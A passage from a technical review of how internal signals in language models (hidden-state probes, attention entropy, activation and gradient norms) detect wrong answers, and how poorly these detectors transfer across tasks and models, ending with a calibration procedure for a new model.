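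*The Confidence Manifold* controlled for difficulty by giving the models a correct and an incorrect answer to every TruthfulQA question. A probe that used only answer length reached an AUROC of 0.54, so length explains little of the 0.80 to 0.97 that probes on hidden states achieved. The paper also reports correlations below 0.15 in absolute value with several summary statistics, including the L2 norm of the hidden state. The norm was therefore apparently uninformative on this question set, although the direction of the hidden state was informative.

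### Nineteen feature sets on familiar and new tasks

Studies of internal signals often change the features, the classifier, the prompt and the labels all at once, which makes it hard to tell why one method beats another. Srey and colleagues held the rest of the setup fixed while comparing 19 sets of features. They used five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and seven datasets in three formats:

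- Short answers: TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects.
- Yes or no: BoolQ, which supplies a passage, and StrategyQA, which requires several implicit steps.
- Multiple choice: ARC, with science questions, and CommonsenseQA.

For each combination of model and dataset, a linear probe was trained on each set of features, with about 1,000 questions in total for training and testing. The features came from hidden states, attention weights and output probabilities, alone or combined.

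The study does not directly include any of this report's three signals. It uses attention weights but not their entropy, hidden states but not their norms, and no gradients. A linear probe on a hidden state cannot compute the state's norm, because the norm depends on the squares of the coordinates.

For each attention head, the lookback ratio is the average attention to a prompt token divided by the sum of that average and the average attention to a generated token. It is 0.5 when the two averages are equal. Internal variance combines output entropy with two measures of how the hidden state varies across layers. The first, circular variance, scales each layer's average vector to length 1, averages the results and subtracts the length of that average from 1. For two layers, it is 0 if their vectors point the same way, 0.29 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. The second is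 the log-determinant of the covariance between layers. Unlike circular variance, it depends on activation magnitude, so doubling every hidden state raises it by about 1.39 (log 4).

The table shows average AUROCs. The first column of results covers all five models, while the transfer results are for Qwen3-8B:

| Features | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden state | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
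| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Covariance determinant alone | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Output entropy alone | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, few features outperformed hidden states and attention weights. Both also worked fairly well on a new dataset in the same format. When the format changed, the lookback ratio went from being one of the best features to performing close to chance, while the performance of internal variance barely changed. A probe with hundreds or thousands of inputs can learn details specific to one format, such as how heads attend to a list of options. A probe on internal variance has only three inputs, so it is less able to learn such details.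 More flexible probes generally transferred worse.

A probe with few inputs can still be unstable, as the last two rows show. A linear probe on a single number fits only a sign and a threshold, and the wrong sign can push its AUROC below 0.5. Srey and colleagues found that probes on the covariance determinant or circular variance sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders when trained on questions from different datasets. They warn that the higher AUROC on new datasets reflects this instability rather than an improvement in the feature.

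Part of the instability may come from the training procedure. Training stopped once the AUROC on validation questions had not improved for 20 passes through the data. With a single input, that AUROC stays the same until the weight changes sign, so training could have stopped before correcting a bad starting value. Average attention entropy, total gradient norm and activation norm are also single numbers, so whatever the cause, developers should check on several datasets whether higher values indicate more or less uncertainty before trusting them.

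In Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention features also lost much of their advantage in new formats. But the ranking of individual features changed considerably, and no feature was best in both models.

Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven datasets together and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The table gives the average AUROC over eight subject areas:

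| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Output entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Internal variance again transferred better than the hidden state in two of the three models, but it did no better than output entropy read in the usual direction, with higher values meaning more uncertainty. When a signal is a single number with a plausible direction, it may be safer to fix that direction in advance than to learn it from one dataset.

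### Whether correctness has one direction

A linear probe assigns a weight to every coordinate of the hidden state, and these weights define a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. If that direction were the same for all tasks, a probe trained on trivia would work on math. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, for seven tasks that included trivia, reading comprehension, biology and math.

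Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The exception was TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general factual questions, with a similarity above 0.7. When the researchers trained probes that could use only a few coordinates, most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of those coordinates, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%.

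"Orthogonal" overstates the result, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The angle between two probes can also be misleading. If two coordinates always have the same value, a probe that uses only one of them and a probe that uses only the other are perpendicular but give identical scores. Testing each probe on the other tasks avoids this problem, and most probes did clearly worse on those tasks than probes trained on them. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, but the correlation was only 0.59, so similarity accounted for about a third of the variation.

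Azizian and colleagues next trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. It still performed much worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. A weighted combination of the six separate directions also performed worse, even when they chose the weights using the seventh task's labels.

*The Confidence Manifold* reports a more encouraging result. Its TruthfulQA probes transferred poorly to SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, but training on three datasets at once, always leaving out the one used for testing, helped all of the larger models. The table gives average AUROCs on the three question sets:

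| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |

The GPT-2 models gained little, but they are smaller than the others and also not instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not separate the effects of size and instruction tuning. The averages also exclude HaluEval, a question set on which the probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the cosine between the two probe directions had an absolute value of only 0.08.

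The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different baselines for joint training. *The Confidence Manifold* compares it with training on one other dataset, while Azizian and colleagues compare it with training on the target task. A jointly trained probe can do much better than a probe trained on one other dataset and still do worse than one trained on the target task. Azizian and colleagues' tasks were also more varied, since they included math.

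Another difference is that *The Confidence Manifold* supplied the models with correct and incorrect answers, while Azizian and colleagues graded answers that the models wrote themselves. Srey and colleagues also used the models' own answers, and their hidden-state probes did little better than chance on longer texts despite training on seven datasets. Joint training on hidden states therefore looks useful for related factual tasks with supplied answers, but much less reliable for text that a model writes freely.

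Probes can transfer poorly even between closely related tasks. Questions in both FinQA and TAT-QA ask for numbers from company filings, but moving Wang's probes from either dataset to the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probes typically did worse than the output scores.

A new language can change a signal's scale as well as its direction. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and tested six models in both languages. Token probabilities were systematically lower and more variable for the Arabic answers, so the researchers had to rescale the features separately for each language before they could use a classifier trained on one language on the other. Even then, detection was worse after transfer in every model, by amounts that depended on the model and the direction of transfer. A fixed threshold set on the English questions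 would have been even less likely to work on the Arabic ones, although the questions had the same meaning.

When a rule fails on a new task, refitting it on that task helps show why. If the AUROC recovers, as it did on HaluEval, the hidden states still contain the information, but in another direction. If it stays low, the signal may carry little information about errors on that task, or the labels may be poor. For a single number such as an activation norm, refitting can raise the AUROC only by reversing the sign.

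## Testing whether a signal keeps its meaning in another model

Even within one model, a rule for finding errors often fails on a new task until someone refits it. Another model also differs in its weights, usually in its number of layers and heads, and possibly in the gaps in its knowledge. To test whether a signal keeps its meaning, a researcher has to fit a rule on some models and then apply it, unchanged, to a model not used in the fitting.

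### Leave-one-model-out testing

With four models, A to D, the test works like this:

1. Collect and grade answers from all four models, and measure the signal in the same way in each.
2. Fit a rule on the answers from A, B and C.
3. Freeze the whole rule, including its sign, its coefficients and any constants used for rescaling.
4. Score D's answers with the frozen rule, then use D's grades only to compute the AUROC.
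5. Repeat the process with A, B and C as the held-out model.

The AUROC shows whether the direction carries over. Testing a shared threshold also requires counting how many of D's wrong answers and how many of its correct answers fall above the frozen threshold.

As with a new task, refitting the rule on D helps show whether a failure lies in the rule or in the signal.

Holding out a whole model family makes the test more convincing than holding out one member, because models from one developer often share training data and design. The held-out models should also answer questions that were not used to train the probe. Different models tend to miss the same hard questions, and a probe with many inputs could learn to recognize those questions.

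### Good results after refitting in three families

Published work more often refits a method in each model. *DUD* (Bu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a strong example. Its method, Decoupled Update Dynamics, measures how attention and MLP layers respond to noise in the input. It first runs the model normally and saves the output of every attention and MLP step. It then adds random noise to the vectors of the input tokens, which lowers the probability of the answer. Finally, it repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved output of a single attention or MLP step.

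Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.8 in the normal run and 0.3 in the noisy one, and restoring the clean attention output of layer 5 in the noisy run lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.2. The score for that step is (0.2 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = −0.2. Most scores are negative, probably because a single clean component doesn't fit with the noisy components around it. Scores tended to be more negative for wrong answers than for correct ones.

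A small neural network then learns to predict errors from the scores of all layers. Bu and colleagues trained one for each combination of three models and four question sets:

| Model | Inputs to the network | AUROC on the four sets | Best single-layer score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 0.80–0.95 | An MLP, on all four sets |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 0.82–0.86 | Attention, on all four sets |
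| Gemma-2-9B | 84 | 0.82–0.87 | Attention, on all four sets |

The method beat every comparison method in all 12 combinations, so it replicates well. However, a network trained on one model cannot run on another, because it takes two inputs per layer and the models have 32, 28 and 42 layers. A simpler rule that uses only Llama's best layer might not transfer either, because that layer is an MLP and attention was more informative in the other two models.

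In an appendix on "cross-model generalization", Bu and colleagues train networks on one question set and test them on another, within Qwen and within Gemma. The AUROCs range from 0.72 to 0.83, which is good evidence of transfer between tasks. No network was tested on a model other than the one it was trained on, so these results don't test the paper's conclusion that the indicator is invariant across architectures. One way to test it would be to average the scores over, say, ten equal bands of depth, so that every model supplies the same 20 inputs, then train on all but one model and test on the one left out.

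### Gradient norms in a held-out model

Grünefeld and colleagues did run a leave-one-model-out test, on the squared gradient norm that they derive as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For each of their four models, a logistic regression learned to predict correctness from the other three. They tested the raw norm, the norm divided by the squared length of the model's weight vector, and the raw norm together with the aleatoric estimate p(1 − p), which uses only output probabilities. The table adds the AUROC from refitting the raw norm in each model:

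| Question set and model | Refitted | Transferred, raw | Transferred, divided | Transferred, with output term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TruthfulQA, average** | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| **TriviaQA, average** | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
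| Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The transferred rules did no better than chance on average, and for Phi-4 the raw norm fell to 0.37 and 0.40.

Most of this failure comes from the transferred rule having the wrong sign. A rule fitted on one number can only rank the held-out model's answers by increasing or decreasing norm. In five of the eight cases, the refitted and transferred AUROCs add up to exactly 1.00, as they would if the transferred rule had reversed the ranking. Phi-4's norm was as informative on TruthfulQA after transfer as before, but the rule ranked the answers in the wrong direction.

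Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the norm has no consistent direction across models. That may be true, but the test cannot establish it, because combining several models can produce a wrong sign even when all of them agree. Suppose two training models have these norms:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Model B | 10, 11, 12 | 13 |

Within each model, every wrong answer has a larger norm than every correct one. But B has larger norms overall and makes fewer mistakes, so the average norm across both models is 8.5 for correct answers and 5.5 for wrong ones. In a regression on the combined data, a larger norm therefore predicts a correct answer. This regression would have an AUROC of zero on a third model that follows the same pattern as A and B.

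In the published results, differences between models did influence the sign. Dividing by the length of the weight vector rescales all of a model's norms by one constant, so it can change how they compare with another model's norms but not the order of answers within any model. This reversed the learned direction in two cases, changing 0.53 to 0.47 for Llama 3.2 on TruthfulQA and 0.45 to 0.55 for OLMo on TriviaQA.

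A more direct test would fix the direction in advance, so that a larger norm always counts as more doubt, and report the AUROC for each model. Grünefeld and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between the norm and P(True) in all four models and on both question sets, so larger norms tended to go with lower confidence. This is a fixed-direction result, but it concerns confidence rather than errors.

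The small number of models limits the evidence more than the number of questions does. TriviaQA supplied thousands of answers per model, but transfer was tested on only four models, two of them Llama models. If a coin toss decided the signal's direction in each model, all four would agree one time in eight. Even agreement among all four would therefore have been only modest evidence for a general rule.

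### The output term

Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the 0.61 for Phi-4 in the last column entirely to the output term, which they argue transfers because it depends only on probabilities. Their argument is reasonable about scale, because p(1 − p) lies between 0 and 0.25 in every model, and 0.09 always corresponds to a probability of 0.9 or 0.1.

Results from the other models do not support a general claim. When refitted in Llama 3.2, the output term alone scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on TriviaQA, the highest of the four models on both sets, but the transferred combination did worst in that model, at 0.33 and 0.35. Without Phi-4, the combination averages 0.44 on TruthfulQA and 0.39 on TriviaQA. The gradient norm may have lowered the combination's scores, but there are no transfer results for the output term alone to settle this.

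### Why each model has its own scale

The squared gradient norm leaves out the constant σ², the unknown variance of each weight, which can differ between models. If answers from two models both have a squared norm of 4, but σ² is 0.01 in one model and 0.04 in the other, their epistemic variances are 0.04 and 0.16.

Activation and gradient norms can differ even between models that behave identically. For example, if we multiply an RMSNorm model's input token vectors and every matrix that writes to its residual stream by ten, the stream's activation norms become ten times as large at every layer. The gradients for the enlarged matrices shrink to a tenth of their former size, because a fixed change to a larger weight has less effect. The predictions stay the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the RMSNorm formula, because normalization removes the factor of ten before each attention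 and MLP step and before the final logits.

Two other changes also preserve every prediction. One is to reorder the attention heads in a layer. The other is to rotate the residual stream, which turns all of its vectors in the same way, with matching changes to the matrices that read from it and write to it. The signals respond as follows:

| Change | Average attention entropy | Activation norm | Gradient norm |
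|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the heads | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate the stream | Same | Same | Same |
| Make the stream ten times as long | Same | Ten times as large | Smaller |

Two models with identical behavior can have any ratio between their activation norms, so a threshold on the norm cannot mean the same thing in every model. Attention entropy does not have this problem, but it is still hard to compare across models because training and design produce other differences, such as stronger or weaker attention sinks.

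The example also casts doubt on dividing by the weights. Enlarging the matrices lowers the squared gradient norm 100-fold and raises the squared length of the weights 100-fold. Dividing the first by the second turns a 100-fold difference between two equivalent models into a 10,000-fold difference, whereas multiplying them would cancel it. Even a better constant could raise the AUROC within a held-out model only by correcting the signal's sign, because multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking.

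### Attention heads in three models

In the closest published comparison for attention, Van Dijk compared the heads that the lasso penalty kept in the probes of three models. A head counted as shared between models if each model's probes selected the same position, such as head 6 of layer 14, on at least one question set. Two models shared a few positions, but no position was shared by all three.

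The selected heads were also spread differently over the layers:

| Part of the model | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of layers | 15.5% | 28.1% | 33.8% |
| Middle third | 53.5% | 35.9% | 46.3% |
| Last third | 31.0% | 35.9% | 20.0% |

More than half of Llama's selected heads were in the middle layers, while Qwen's were spread almost evenly.

The lack of shared heads is close to what chance would produce, though it seems to count against a common mechanism. The percentages fit about 70 selected heads per model, out of 672 in Llama, 1,152 in Qwen and 1,024 in Mistral. If the probes had picked 70 heads at random in each model, the expected number of positions shared by all three would be about 0.3, and the most likely number would be zero.

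Matching heads by position is also the wrong comparison. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order in which the heads are numbered is arbitrary. Two copies of a model with their heads in different orders within each layer would compute the same thing but could have no selected positions in common. Layer numbers are not arbitrary, but the same number can mean a different relative depth in another model. Layer 14 is halfway through Llama's 28 layers but well before the middle of Qwen's 36.

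Comparing selected heads by position fails even within a single model, where the correct match is known. Head 6 of layer 14 is the same head on every task, yet van Dijk found no head that the probes selected on all four question sets. The heads carry overlapping information, so the penalty drops some that would have worked equally well. The selected positions are therefore weak evidence of which heads matter.

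A better test would match heads by their behavior. A researcher could run two models on the same texts, record each head's entropy at every word, and pair the heads whose entropies rise and fall together. Gurnee and colleagues similarly matched neurons between copies of GPT-2 by their activations. The researcher could then copy each coefficient from the first model's probe to the matching head in the second and measure the AUROC without refitting. Van Dijk's comparison doesn't cover the signs of the coefficients or their performance in another model.

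RAUQ avoids the problem by using a rule to choose attention heads, and it always treats less attention to the preceding token as a sign of more uncertainty. Its good results in nine models are the best evidence that an attention signal can have the same direction across models, although much of its accuracy comes from token probabilities.

### Activation norms and attention entropy in the same four models

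Zhang and colleagues measured activation norms and attention entropy in the same models, which allows a direct comparison. They correlated each signal with the activity of the sparse autoencoder features that they associate with reasoning, and with output entropy:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With output entropy** | | | | |
| Activation norm | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
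| Attention entropy | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| **With reasoning features** | | | | |
| Activation norm | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Attention entropy | −0.51 | −0.54 | −0.53 | 0.02 |

Both signals rise with output entropy in all four models. Among the three signals, this is the clearest case of a relationship keeping the same direction across models, although three of the four models belong to one family. Attention entropy, by contrast, has a clearly negative relationship with reasoning features in Qwen3 and none in Llama 3.

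How far to trust these numbers depends on how Zhang and colleagues computed them. All are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. For reasoning features, the calculation combines all layers, and this can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose two tokens have these values in two layers:

| | Norm | Feature activity |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer, token 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Early layer, token 2 | 12 | 1 |
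| Late layer, token 1 | 100 | 9 |
| Late layer, token 2 | 120 | 8 |

Within each layer, the token with the larger norm has the lower feature activity. Over all four rows, the Spearman correlation is 0.6 because both quantities are larger in the late layer. The high correlations between norms and reasoning features may largely reflect depth, and depth may also confound the results for attention entropy. The contrast between Qwen3 and Llama 3 could arise because average attention entropy changes with depth in only one family, even if the models treat a particular token the same way.

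The correlations with output entropy are more reliable. They use only the last quarter of the layers, and a token's output entropy is the same whichever layer supplies the norm, so growth with depth cannot inflate them. Other factors could still affect them, such as a token's position in the response, because attention entropy tends to grow with the number of tokens available to attend to.

The result for attention entropy also depends on how the entropy is computed. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* found a correlation of −0.19 between attention entropy and output entropy in Qwen3 reasoning text, while the table has values of 0.23 to 0.32 for the same model family. That paper averages the attention weights over heads before computing the entropy and corrects for length, whereas Zhang and colleagues compute an entropy for each head and do not correct for length. Researchers need to use the same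 formula for every model before comparing the signs of the correlations.

Zhang and colleagues present the norm as better than several alternatives, but two of these partly measure the norm themselves. One applies softmax directly to the coordinates of the hidden state and takes the entropy. This gives 0.58 nats for the vector (1, 0) and almost zero for (10, 0), so lengthening a vector lowers its score. The other multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, and the published formula omits the final normalization, so length lowers this score too. This effect of length may explain why both alternatives correlate negatively with output entropy in every model.

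A shared direction with respect to output entropy does not guarantee one with respect to errors. If a norm has a correlation of 0.63 with output entropy, and output entropy has a correlation of 0.4 with being wrong, the correlation between the norm and being wrong can lie anywhere in the range

0.63 × 0.4 ± √(1 − 0.63²) × √(1 − 0.4²)

which runs from −0.46 to 0.96. In practice, the direction did vary between math and factual questions in Qwen3-4B. To use the norm as a substitute for output entropy, a developer might rely on the shared direction. But output entropy is easier to obtain, and the norm would be useful only for what it adds.

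### Norms in vision transformers with the same architecture

All the comparisons so far involve models that differ in both architecture and training. *Mahalanobis++* compares image classifiers that share an architecture, which helps to separate the effects of the two. It studies a detector for images that belong to none of a classifier's categories. The detector models each category's feature vectors as a cloud of points with its own center and a spread shared by all categories. It then measures how far a new image's feature vector lies from the nearest center, relative to that spread, and flags distant images as unfamiliar.

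If the features in each category were distributed as assumed, their norms would vary little within a category. This was roughly true of a version of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 trained with AugReg, a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization. In other versions of ViT-B/16, some images had norms far from the average, and the distributions of norms were skewed in different directions.

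These differences affected the detector. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that it accepted, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. All four versions of ViT-B/16 first trained on ImageNet-21k, a large image collection:

| Version | Classification accuracy | Accepted, original features | Accepted, features scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
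| Original training | 81.8% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| MIIL | 84.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| AugReg, second version | 85.1% | 54.2% | 38.2% |

The two AugReg versions have almost the same accuracy, but the detector missed twice as many unfamiliar images with one as with the other. Scaling every feature vector to a length of 1, which discards the norm, narrowed the gap from 28.5 percentage points to 9.9. Across 44 classifiers of many architectures, this scaling improved the detector in all but three.

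In a different classifier, SwinV2-B, the detector missed many unfamiliar images because they had small norms, and it scored images with small norms as familiar whether or not they were. The norm carried some information, since it differed between familiar and unfamiliar images, but the detector used that difference in the wrong direction.

Training can therefore change what a norm means even when the architecture stays fixed. This evidence concerns unfamiliar images, not wrong answers from language models. The closest evidence for language models comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that the largest activation varied widely when they changed only the training. A threshold chosen for one version of a model may not work for a retrained version.

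### Judging text that another model wrote

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes linear probes trained to detect invented names, dates and citations in long responses. It reports that a probe trained on one model can reliably detect such inventions in text from other models. This tests whether the probe works on text that other models wrote, not whether the signal keeps its meaning inside those models.

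Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each named entity in a response by searching the web and marking whether it found support. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the labeling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The probe reads each token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. On long responses by Llama-3.3-70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text.

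To evaluate another model's text with a probe, we run the text through the model the probe was trained on. The probe uses the resulting hidden states, not the attention weights, activations or gradients of the model that wrote the text.

Suppose one model writes that the capital of Australia is Canberra after giving "Canberra" a probability of only 0.4, and a second model that has learned the correct answer reads the sentence. The second model's probe should detect no error, which is correct for the sentence but misses the first model's uncertainty. If both models have learned the same false claim, the first model's confidence and the second model's probe may both fail to reveal the mistake.

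A developer can use a probe on an open model to check text from a commercial service that gives no access to its model's internals. If the probe works nearly as well on other models' text as on the open model's own, it must rely largely on how the content compares with what the open model learned in training. The open model didn't generate the other models' text, so the probe can't be detecting uncertainty that arose while generating it.

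Obeso and colleagues also found that labeled responses from one model can train effective probes on other models. Each probe is still fitted afresh, so this is again replication. Reusing the labels makes refitting less work, because producing them took the most effort.

### Aligning directions between models

Attention entropy and the norms are single numbers that stay the same when the residual stream rotates. The rotation also leaves all predictions unchanged, but it changes the coordinates of every direction that a linear probe uses, so a direction's coordinates in one model have no meaning in another. A researcher has to find out how the two models' spaces correspond before moving a probe between them.

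One approach fits a matrix M that predicts model A's hidden states from model B's, using the same texts in both:

h_A ≈ M h_B

If w is the direction of A's probe, then w · h_A ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B, so Mᵀw is the corresponding direction in B. Fitting M requires text but no graded answers from B.

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2022, need no such matrix. The method chooses a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describes every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor. If an input has the vector (3, 4) in one model and two anchors have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the similarities are 0.6 and 0.8. A second model whose space is rotated by 90 degrees and twice as large might have (−8, 6) for the input and (0, 2) and (−2, 0) for the anchors. The similarities are the same, so a classifier trained on the first model's similarities can run on the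 second's. Moschella and colleagues used this method to connect parts of separately trained networks for tasks such as classification and image reconstruction.

Those experiments did not concern uncertainty, and the method discards activation magnitude by design. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so the norms of 5 and 10 in the example are lost. The method could help transfer a probe that uses the direction of a hidden state, but not a rule based on activation magnitude.

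Alignment has a further problem when the signal is uncertainty, because the probe learned to predict model A's errors and the developer wants to predict B's. Suppose each model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and 15 of those questions are the same. A perfect predictor of A's errors would flag 15 of B's 30 wrong answers and 15 of its 70 correct ones, giving an AUROC of only 0.64 for B's errors. If the matrix M only reconstructs what A would have computed, even a perfect alignment could do no better. For a higher AUROC, the aligned state has to preserve information about which questions B itself gets wrong.

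A test of alignment therefore also needs to ask model A the same question and use A's uncertainty as a baseline score for B. If an aligned probe does no better than this baseline, it has detected only which questions are hard for models in general. Neither the leave-one-model-out test of gradient norms nor the comparison of attention heads used alignment.

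## Calibrating the signals for a new model

Neither the scale nor the direction of an internal signal reliably carries over between models, so a developer who adopts an untested model has to measure both. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on several hundred prompts from the intended task and record each signal at every layer, leaving out the first token.
2. Convert the raw values to percentiles within that model, one layer at a time.
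3. Grade some of the answers and check whether high percentiles go with wrong answers or correct ones.
4. Fit a small linear probe to the percentiles and the output probabilities.
5. Set a threshold using graded answers that played no part in fitting the probe.
6. Recheck everything after fine-tuning or quantization.

### What percentiles can and cannot repair

The percentile of a reading is the share of reference readings from the same model and layer that are no larger. In the following invented example, an answer's last token has a norm of 240 at a late layer in each of two models:

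| Invented readings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile of a norm of 240 | 95th | 40th |
| Norm at the 95th percentile | 240 | 460 |
| Answers above a norm of 240 | 5% | 60% |
| Answers above the 95th percentile | 5% | 5% |

A norm of 240 is unusually large in model A but slightly below the median in model B, so a threshold of 240 would flag most of B's answers. A threshold set at each model's own 95th percentile flags 5% of answers in both. Converting norms to percentiles also removes differences in scale between models that behave identically, because multiplying every norm in a layer by ten leaves the percentiles unchanged. Dividing by the length of the weight vector does not remove these differences.

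Converting norms to percentiles does not correct for a model in which the norm's relationship to errors is reversed. Suppose 30% of A's answers with above-median norms are wrong, compared with 10% of the others, and B has the opposite pattern. If the norm carries no further information about errors, its AUROC is 0.66 in A and 0.34 in B. The conversion leaves both values unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order. The developer has to subtract B's percentiles from 100, but needs graded answers to discover the reversal.

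A percentile threshold fixes the share of answers that are flagged, but a flagged answer may still be more likely to be wrong in one model than in another. If a model gets 40% of its answers wrong, a rule that flags 5% of all answers can catch at most one error in eight.

The reference prompts should resemble the intended use, since a norm at the 95th percentile for trivia questions may be ordinary for competition math. Attention entropy tends to grow with the number of available tokens, so the developer should build separate references for short and long texts. With 200 reference answers, a rule meant to flag 5% of future answers could easily flag from 2% to 8%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%, and the extra answers don't need to be graded.

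### How many answers to grade

Srey and colleagues varied the number of graded answers used to train probes on Qwen3-8B. Performance reached a useful level at about 128 to 256 answers and improved only modestly beyond that. They tested the probes on questions from the same datasets used for training, so the figure applies to tasks the probes were trained on.

Checking the direction of a weak signal can take as many graded answers as fitting a probe. If a signal's true AUROC is 0.60, a standard approximation for sampling error gives these 95% ranges for the measured value:

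| Graded answers | Wrong answers among them | Likely AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 0.42–0.78 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.51–0.69 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.41–0.79 |

A developer who grades only 50 answers could easily misjudge whether high values of the signal indicate right or wrong answers. The same can happen with 200 answers if only ten are wrong, so a developer with an accurate model needs to grade more answers or ask harder questions.

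The probe should have few inputs, such as the percentiles of each signal averaged over the middle and late layers, plus output entropy. Srey and colleagues found that neural-network probes could improve weak signals with few inputs, but added little to hidden states and attention features. The more flexible probes also transferred worse to new tasks, so a linear probe is the safer default.

The threshold depends on which mistakes matter. A developer who wants to catch 80% of errors can find the threshold that catches 80% of them in held-out answers, then count how many correct answers it also flags. With 40 errors in the held-out set, the true catch rate could differ from 80% by about 12 percentage points.

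### Adding output probabilities to hidden states

Adding a few features of the output to a probe trained on hidden states can make it less dependent on one task. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, call these features "data-agnostic" because their definitions don't change with the subject of the question. For multiple-choice questions, Ha and Vo used the four option probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short answers, they used the mean and maximum of each token's −log p and output entropy.

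They added these four or five numbers to the 4,096 coordinates of a middle-layer hidden state, trained a random forest on one or two datasets and tested it on another. The table gives AUROCs, each averaged over nine such transfers:

| Model and question format | Hidden state | With output features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 0.69 | 0.71 |
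| Llama 2 7B, short answers | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B, short answers | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Accuracy at classifying answers as correct or incorrect rose in 33 of the 36 transfers, stayed the same in one and fell in two. But individual judgments changed in both directions. When Ha and Vo trained on RACE (reading comprehension) and tested on MMLU with Llama 2, the output features corrected 251 of the probe's wrong judgments and made 199 of its correct ones wrong.

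All three exceptions involved SWAG, a set of commonsense questions about what happens next. Ha and Vo suggest that some probes gave the output features too little weight, as Llama 2's SWAG probe did. This could explain the transfer with no change, where the probe was trained on SWAG. It explains the two declines less well, because those probes were trained on other datasets and only tested on SWAG.

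Ha and Vo also expected output features to help more when they kept only the 300 hidden-state coordinates most correlated with correctness, and less when they used five layers. This order held in 24 of the 36 transfers. They compared hidden states with and without the output features, but didn't test the output features alone, so the hidden states may have contributed little to some of the better results. They also tested each probe only on the language model it was trained on. Adding output features is a sensible default for new tasks, but these experiments don't show that it helps a probe work on a new model.

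### Features of the path of MLP updates

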